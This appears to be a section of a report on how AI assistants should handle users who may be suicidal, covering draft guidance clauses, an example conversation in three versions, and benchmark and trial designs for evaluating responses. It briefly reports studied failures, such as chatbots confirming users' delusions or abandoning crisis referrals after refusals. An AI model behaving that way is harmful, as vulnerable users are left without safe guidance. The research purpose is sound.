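The main evidence for naming a crisis service is that most suicidal callers to the Lifeline said the call had helped. There is much less evidence that seeing the number makes people call. More than half of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had never tried a helpline. This is why the clause requires an explanation as well as a number. For example, the assistant can tell a user who fears a visit from the police that Lifeline counselors rarely send emergency services. It could also offer to practice the call with the user, as Kaveladze and colleagues suggest.

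The clause doesn't specify how often the assistant should repeat the suggestion. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but acknowledge that the right amount of persistence is unknown. A sensible default would be to ask what puts the user off, then return to the suggestion if the danger increases or the user becomes more willing. Developers shouldn't assume that newer models will handle this better, because in all five pairs of versions tested, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

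A specification can make personal wording a default rather than a strict rule, because stock phrases can put people off but don't always do harm. In *Put your personality into the call*, Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 Australian men who had used helplines. One joked that the counselor could email him whatever the counselor was reading from. But templates at Crisis Text Line were linked to only slightly lower ratings, so the evidence doesn't support banning familiar phrases. Contact details shouldn't be improvised, because the model may get a phone number wrong.

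The same interviews show why the order of listening and advice should be a matter of judgment. One man said that listening was great but something more helpful had to follow. Another wasn't ready to take the advice he got. A third suggested that counselors ask whether the caller wants them to listen or help with a solution, and an assistant can ask too. But not everyone will be able to answer. A fourth man said he had been in no state to make decisions and needed someone to tell him what to do.

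Asking permission comes from trauma-informed care, and no study described here has tested it on its own. It is a default because it takes one short sentence and leaves the user some control. The assistant asks about suicide without asking permission first, because that question is a required step.

The assistant must be honest about its limits for a practical reason as well as an ethical one. A user who believes that it has alerted somebody may not call for help. The American Psychological Association wants developers to disclose persistently that the user is talking to an AI, but a disclaimer in every reply would leave less room for everything else. The draft clause requires the disclosure before the user relies on the assistant for something it can't do.

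A model specification also can't govern what users see when the product stops the model from replying. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes a test message telling Claude that the writer was suicidal and needed immediate help. The only response was a notice about a message limit. The test dates from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, but this problem still has to be solved in the product around the model.

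Under the clause on a trusted person, the assistant helps the user choose someone, because the obvious person, such as a partner or parent, may be part of the problem. One expert told Ajmani and colleagues that an assistant could say, "Let's name people in your life and see who may be supportive." The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for one-tap links to parents and counselors, and for follow-up messages 24 to 72 hours later. With the user's permission, an assistant with memory could ask two days later whether they had managed to talk to the person they chose.

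An assistant should decide when to suggest urgent help based on what the user says, not on a prediction of who will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who cofounded the first suicide prevention center, that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide within the next couple of years. An assistant that treated all hundred as emergencies would push many of them away. When one of the men in the Australian interviews disclosed suicidal thoughts, he was immediately advised to call an ambulance. He compared this to going to an emergency room where nobody asks where the pain is.

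If someone intends to act on suicidal thoughts tonight, the assistant should stop accommodating their preference to be left alone. Kaveladze and colleagues, who otherwise stress the user's choice, agree that it should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back. Current chatbots are only slightly more persistent when the user intends to die. In Nepal and colleagues' study, they kept recommending help through an average of 4.3 refusals in that case, compared with 3.0 when the user had only wished to be dead.

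The clause on ordinary sadness is the hardest to apply because the same theme can be harmless or serious. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden among the signs of suicidal thinking, but not wanting to burden others was the most common reason people gave Varadarajan and colleagues for using AI. An assistant should ask about suicide when a user says "My sister would be better off without me," but not when the user says only "I don't want to bother my sister with this."

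Comfort isn't always the right response to a user who is distressed but not in crisis. An expert who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani and colleagues that reassurance from a chatbot can reinforce the condition. Telling such a user that it's all right not to know may help more.

### One conversation in three versions

Suppose the owner of a café in Ohio asks an assistant late at night to help write a notice telling the staff that the café will close on Friday after eleven years. He adds, "At least after Friday nobody will have to put up with me." He may mean only that his staff will no longer have him as a boss. Each version of the conversation below has three messages from him and three replies from the assistant.

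In the first version, the developer has scripted everything. The assistant says it is sorry he is going through a difficult time and asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" He says he has them sometimes, at night, but isn't going to do anything. The assistant thanks him for sharing, gives the 988 number and describes a breathing exercise. He writes that he doesn't want to talk to a stranger and just needs to finish the notice. The assistant gives the number again and asks whether there is anyone he trusts.

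The script brought out suicidal thoughts that he might not have mentioned and gave him a number to call if the night gets worse. The developer can also check every step easily. But the assistant ignored both his objection and his request. He still has no notice, and he may close the window before answering the last question, which was the most useful. If he comes back tomorrow, he will probably leave out the remark about Friday.

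In the second version, the assistant adapts freely. It says that eleven years is a long time to work beside people and asks what he dreads most about telling them. He says he dreads facing Marta, who turned down another job to stay. The assistant suggests telling her in person before the notice goes up and offers a first paragraph. He likes it and says the assistant is easier to talk to than his wife, who has enough to worry about. The assistant finishes the notice and tells him to come back whenever he needs to talk.

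He would probably rate this conversation highly. The assistant understood the practical problem and gave good advice about Marta. But it never found out about his thoughts at night, because it went along when he moved to a subject he found easier to discuss. It also let him confide in it instead of his wife without asking why he couldn't tell her. A reviewer who scored only warmth and helpfulness would miss both problems.

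In the third version, the assistant has required steps but chooses its own words. It begins, "I'll help you write this. After eleven years, it must be hard to tell them. When you say nobody will have to put up with you, are you thinking about killing yourself?" As in the first version, the user says he sometimes does, at night, but isn't going to do anything.

The second reply reads, "I'm glad you told me. I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or send anyone. If the thoughts get stronger, you can call or text 988 and talk to a counselor. Is tonight any different from other nights?" He says tonight is no different and that he has no plan. He adds that he can't tell his wife, because she works nights and has enough to worry about.

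The assistant suggests a text that she can read after her shift: "Closing the café has hit me harder than I've let on. Can we talk tomorrow?" It asks whether he would mind getting such a message from her, but doesn't argue about whether he is a burden. Then it gives him a short draft of the notice and suggests he speak to Marta first.

This version finds the danger and still helps with the notice. It also gives him a way to tell his wife that may feel less like a burden. Its risk is that it relies on the model's judgment. The model had to recognize an ambiguous remark as a sign of risk, and another model might have taken it as a joke about being a difficult boss. It also had to take his word that tonight was no different. He might be startled by a question about suicide in a conversation about a notice, although the assistant offers help first, so it's clear that it isn't changing the subject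 to get rid of him. It's also harder than in the first version to check that the model followed the required steps, because the words will differ every time.

If he had answered the first question by saying he meant to do it tonight, the rest of the third version would have to change. The assistant would put the notice aside and tell him to call 911 or 988 now. It would ask who was nearby and urge him to go to them and get away from anything he had thought of using. If he replied he only wanted to finish the notice, it would say the notice could wait and ask again who could be with him.

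## How to test whether an assistant's responses help

In the third version of the café conversation, the assistant's words would differ every time, so a developer who prefers that version needs a good way to test it. A test can measure whether the reply contains what it should, such as a direct question about suicide (presence), whether it suits this person at this moment (fit), or whether the person fares better afterward (outcome).

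A conversation can do well on one of these and badly on another. The fully scripted café conversation did well on presence and badly on fit, and the one that adapted freely did the reverse. Neither transcript shows whether the owner went on to talk to his wife.

A test that only checks whether a reply includes certain things tends to reward long replies. If a rubric has nine criteria for things to include and one for something to avoid, each added sentence may earn a point and will rarely lose one, even if it doesn't apply to the user. On DistressBench, Rein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between length and score among replies to the same conversation.

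A developer can easily check whether a test measures how well replies fit each conversation by writing one generic reply that contains every common element of a supportive response and submitting it, unchanged, to every conversation in the test. If this reply outscores most real models, the test is a poor measure of fit.

### VERA-MH and its simulated users

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One language model talks to the chatbot as the user, and another judges the finished conversation.

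The simulated users come from 100 profiles. Clinicians decided that 30 would be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The developers assigned other traits at random, including age, money problems, isolation and how readily the person discloses suicidal thoughts. They recommend two conversations per profile, with up to 30 turns each. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told them to end the conversation once they expected nothing more useful from it, and many now do so in apparent frustration.

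The judge applies the same rubric to every conversation, unlike DistressBench, which has a separate rubric for each one. The rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the limits of an AI. The judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions and rates each of these five areas as best practice, suboptimal, or high potential for harm.

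Padding a reply raises its score less under this scoring than under DistressBench's. The most serious failure in an area sets the rating for that area, so a good coping exercise can't make up for a missing crisis line. Replies also lose marks for being robotic or repetitive, or for giving resources in an overwhelming way, so the rubric comes closer to measuring fit. Because the judge considers the whole conversation, an assistant can ask a question first and give the crisis line number after hearing the answer.

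VERA-MH is weaker at testing responses to ordinary sadness. Its ten no-risk profiles produce only 20 conversations, so if a chatbot wrongly treats the user as suicidal in two of them, its true error rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The judge also stops evaluating when it finds no risk and no false alarm, so a kind reply to a grieving user gets the same score as a cold one.

### How far to trust its ratings

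*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians on an earlier version of VERA-MH that had ten profiles. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff developed most of VERA-MH. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations. Their agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.77, and the main LLM judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians' agreement was far higher than the 0.36 for voice and choice in the study of advice to abuse victims, probably in part because they answered narrow questions and had practiced together.

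In 63 of the 229 remaining disagreements, one clinician rated the chatbot's behavior best practice and another rated it as having high potential for harm. The four judge models missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category.

The simulated users are a bigger weakness. Clinicians who read the conversations agreed with the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time, and when they disagreed, they nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified. They agreed with the intended openness about suicidal thoughts only 37% of the time. If a user who is supposed to drop hints speaks plainly instead, the chatbot passes an easier test than the developer thinks. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 3 out of 5 and remarked that the users repeated themselves. The developers have since changed the simulation to reduce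 repetition, but they would need to validate it again to know whether the 100 new profiles are more convincing.

In 53% of the ratings, clinicians also found that the chatbot (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro) hadn't established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The 2007 US study of crisis lines found a similar omission.

### Scores that are hard to compare

The 2026 version of VERA-MH covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Belli and colleagues chart each model's ratings area by area instead of giving one overall score, which makes failures easier to find but models harder to rank. Spring Health does give its own AI an overall score, which rose from 76 to 82 after the company used the results to improve the product. Until outsiders repeat the test, that gain is weak evidence that the product became safer, because the company was working toward a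 test its own staff had designed.

Eight of the nine people behind VERA-MH also worked on a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, *Benchmarking the safety of general-purpose large language models for suicide risk detection and response*, as did Ursula Whiteside. Rein and colleagues cite its benchmark, in which no model scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care.

*K-Bench* (2026) reports much better results. It tested 125 configurations of 33 models in 200 conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and situations with no risk. The leading models had combined risk scores above 95 and were also strongly supportive. The two scales aren't comparable, and *K-Bench* may include newer models, but a developer who read only one of these results could conclude that the problem is nearly solved or that no model is close. Results for particular behaviors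 are more useful than totals. On *K-Bench*, the weaker configurations differed most in how well they explored risk.

### Asking the model to assess distress first

One fix is to have the model assess how distressed the user is before it replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 simulated users based on 40 real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion. In each 16-turn conversation, the user went from no distress to mild and then moderate distress. In the last four turns, the user also brought up self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. Distress rose steadily in some conversations, while in others the user spent eight turns at the mild or the moderate stage. Each user appeared both with a delusional belief, such as having a spiritual mission, and without one.

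How fast distress rose had no detectable effect on the average results, but the delusion had a large effect on some models. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users to support in 37% of its replies without the delusion and 8% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had almost no such failures, so Aquilina and colleagues tried their fixes only on the four open models.

In conversations without a delusion, assessing distress first multiplied the odds of a worse rating for enabling harm by 0.36. A delusion multiplied that ratio by 2.69:

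0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97

The benefit almost completely disappeared in the delusional conversations. The models rated the user as moderately distressed in at least 88% of the most dangerous turns, but then often replied as if the delusion were true.

The most effective fix had the model check for delusional beliefs and write itself a recommendation for how to reply. This made the models less likely to confirm a delusion, but it depended on the models recognizing the delusion. One model missed 80% of the delusional turns, and another flagged 62% of the turns from users who were only distressed.

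Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, similarly found across eight models that telling a model a message expressed suicidal thoughts made it more likely to engage but didn't reliably make its reply safer. A response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both risky replies and refusals. Both studies suggest that a specification should include instructions for responding to distress once the model detects it, and that a test of recognition alone would miss the worst failures.

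### Users who follow a script and users who react

Belli and colleagues rejected fixed user messages, like those in DistressBench, because real users respond to what the chatbot has said. A simulated user can answer a question, lose patience or change the subject.

Assistants are harder to compare when users react to their replies. Suppose one assistant annoys the user in its third reply and another doesn't. By the tenth turn, the first assistant's user has stopped confiding in it. A lower score over the whole conversation is fair, because the assistant caused the trouble. But a developer can't tell how well each assistant handles a disclosure in the tenth turn, because the two disclosures follow different conversations. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparison of fixes.

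One suggested test is for a developer to stop a saved conversation at a chosen point, have each assistant write the next reply, and then let the simulated user react. The first reply would show how each assistant handles the same situation, and the rest of the conversation would show what that reply leads to. The drawback is that each assistant has to continue from earlier replies that it might never have written.

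People can also play the user. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Human role players cost more and can't test every new version of a model, but a small set of these conversations would show whether the simulated users are too easy to respond to.

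None of these users is a real person in distress. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared published safety tests with 20,000 real conversations. They warn that nobody knows how closely such tests resemble the way people actually write. (Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has a product in this field.) *K-Bench* reports substantial overlap between its synthetic conversations and real ones. This suggests that simulated users write much as real people do, but it doesn't show that they respond to a reply as a real person would.

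### A test design drawn from crisis lines

Crisis-line research suggests a way to measure how well an assistant's responses fit what a user wants. Suppose a man whose mother died in the spring has told the assistant that he sometimes thinks about suicide but has no plan and feels safe tonight. After the assistant replies, the developer stops the conversation and writes several versions of the man's next message, with the same level of danger but different cues about what he wants. For example, he might ask for help with a practical problem or complain that the assistant doesn't understand.

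Coders or an LLM judge then record whether the next reply mainly listens or mainly moves to planning. The results for two assistants might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| His next message | Assistant A moves to planning | Assistant B moves to planning |
|---|---|---|
| "What do I even say to my sister?" | 80% | 80% |
| "You're not getting it." | 75% | 20% |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives a simple measure of adaptation, which is 5 points for A and 60 for B. An assistant that always used the same order would score zero. The developer should phrase each cue in many ways, because otherwise a model could score well by recognizing a few stock complaints.

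The reverse test is to keep the cue the same and raise the danger. If the man asks what to say to his sister but adds that he intends to die tonight, the assistant should set his question aside and urge him to get emergency help. Current models may not adjust enough. On DistressBench, their average scores were 70.0% when users were planning self-harm and 71.9% when they were acting on it.

Coding every turn in full conversations, as Cox and colleagues did with the Canadian chats, would also show the order of listening and planning. The coding is useful for finding an assistant that follows the same order with everyone, but a developer shouldn't score an assistant by how closely it follows the average curve from those chats.

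Coders should record what a reply does rather than how safe it seems. Clinicians in DistressBench barely agreed on safety, and Rein and colleagues withdrew an analysis that depended on safety labels for each turn. Aquilina and colleagues' annotators agreed very well on whether a reply directed the user to support (alpha 0.88) but much less on whether it validated the user's emotions (0.40) or dismissed them (0.27). Coding for empathy will therefore need narrower questions, more coders or both.

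Each crisis case should also be paired with a version in which the user is only sad. In the sad version, the man writes, "I keep picking up the phone to call her." In the crisis version he adds, "I'd rather be where she is." The assistant should ask about suicide in the crisis version but usually not in the sad one. The developer needs to report how often it asks in each, since an assistant that asks everyone will never miss a crisis. If it asks in 95% of the crisis versions and 60% of the sad ones, it is treating most users who are only sad as if they were in crisis.

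People who have been through a crisis should rate how well replies offer choice and show respect. They could read two replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, then answer specific questions such as "Could you say no to this suggestion?" and "Does this reply treat you as able to decide?" The developer should publish how much the raters disagreed as well as the average. If half find a direct question about suicide respectful and half find it intrusive, the average would describe neither group. Raters will usually be well when they read the replies, so they can't say for certain what would have helped during their crisis.

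### A randomized trial with real users

Only a study of real users can measure outcomes. Aquilina and colleagues cite randomized trials that found short-term reductions in symptoms among users of two earlier, more structured chatbots, Woebot and Tess. They add that systematic reviews found limited evidence that such programs do better than an active comparison. Those trials tested whole programs, so a developer can't use them to determine which of two ways to respond to a suicidal user works better.

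A trial could compare two complete policies to show which one to use, or change one clause to show what it contributes. The draft clause on a trusted person is a good candidate for the second kind of trial, because the evidence for it is only correlational. In both groups, the assistant would ask directly about suicide, refer the user to a crisis service, and give urgent advice if danger was imminent. In one group, it would also suggest talking to someone the user trusts. In the other, it would help the user choose that person and draft the message.

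Software should assign each person to a group once and keep them there. If it assigned each conversation separately, someone who came back the next night could get both policies, and researchers couldn't tell which had helped.

The main outcome could be whether the person contacted someone they trust about how they were feeling within two weeks. As an illustration, suppose 20% would do so under the simpler policy and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25%. The number needed in each group is roughly:

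n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these values, the trial needs about 1,100 people with complete answers in each group. If it can follow up only 54% of participants, the effective rate in the recent Lifeline interviews, it has to enroll about 2,000 per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 people with complete answers per group. Finding enough people is not the main difficulty for a company with a billion weekly users.

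#### Outcomes and follow-up

A phone call to a relative can go badly, so the researchers should also ask whether the contact helped. They should measure distress and suicidal thoughts, use of crisis lines or treatment, suicide attempts, unwanted police visits, and whether the person felt respected. Someone in crisis should probably not have to answer more than a single question about distress, asked before and after the conversation.

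Researchers could follow up with users after a day, two weeks and three months. The first follow-up would show whether relief lasted overnight, and the second would be close to the timing of the Lifeline interviews. The third would show whether people had come to rely more on the assistant and less on friends and family.

Missing answers could distort the result. If an insistent policy drives away the people it annoys, those who remain will make it look successful. The researchers should therefore analyze everyone in their assigned group, report how many people dropped out of each group, and check whether the conclusion holds if they count everyone who didn't answer as having contacted nobody. Interviewers shouldn't know which policy a person had, and they should start with an open question, because the Lifeline research shows how much a direct question can inflate the reported benefits.

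#### Stopping rules

An independent board that includes clinicians and people who have been suicidal should be able to stop the trial. Some events, such as a reply that encourages self-harm or a failure to give emergency advice, should pause it immediately, without waiting for statistical analysis.

For less obvious harms, the board would compare the groups at times fixed in advance. Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good, a board that makes five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. The board should therefore require very strong evidence to stop early for a benefit, but accept weaker evidence to stop for harm, because continuing a harmful policy is the worse mistake.

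A trial with no deaths or suicide attempts couldn't prove that a policy was safe. If none of 1,100 people in a group had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 370. Even a much lower rate would affect many people across the 1.5 million a week who may show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the developer would have to keep monitoring for harm after the trial ended.

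#### Consent

It is hard to weigh a consent form during a crisis, and presenting one could delay help. The assistant could instead invite adults to join the study when they aren't in crisis, much as Whiteside's focus groups wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. The invitation should explain that the assistant will respond in one of two ways, chosen at random, and that both include crisis support. It should also state who will see the data and that leaving the study won't affect access to the assistant. A reminder at the first follow-up would give people another chance to withdraw.

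Asking for consent in advance would make the sample less representative. People who agree may be more comfortable talking about suicide, and those who fear being reported may refuse. A company could avoid this by running the trial as an ordinary product test, but it would then be experimenting on suicidal people without their knowledge. An ethics committee should insist on consent, even though the result may apply less well to someone like the café owner, who never expected to need this kind of help.
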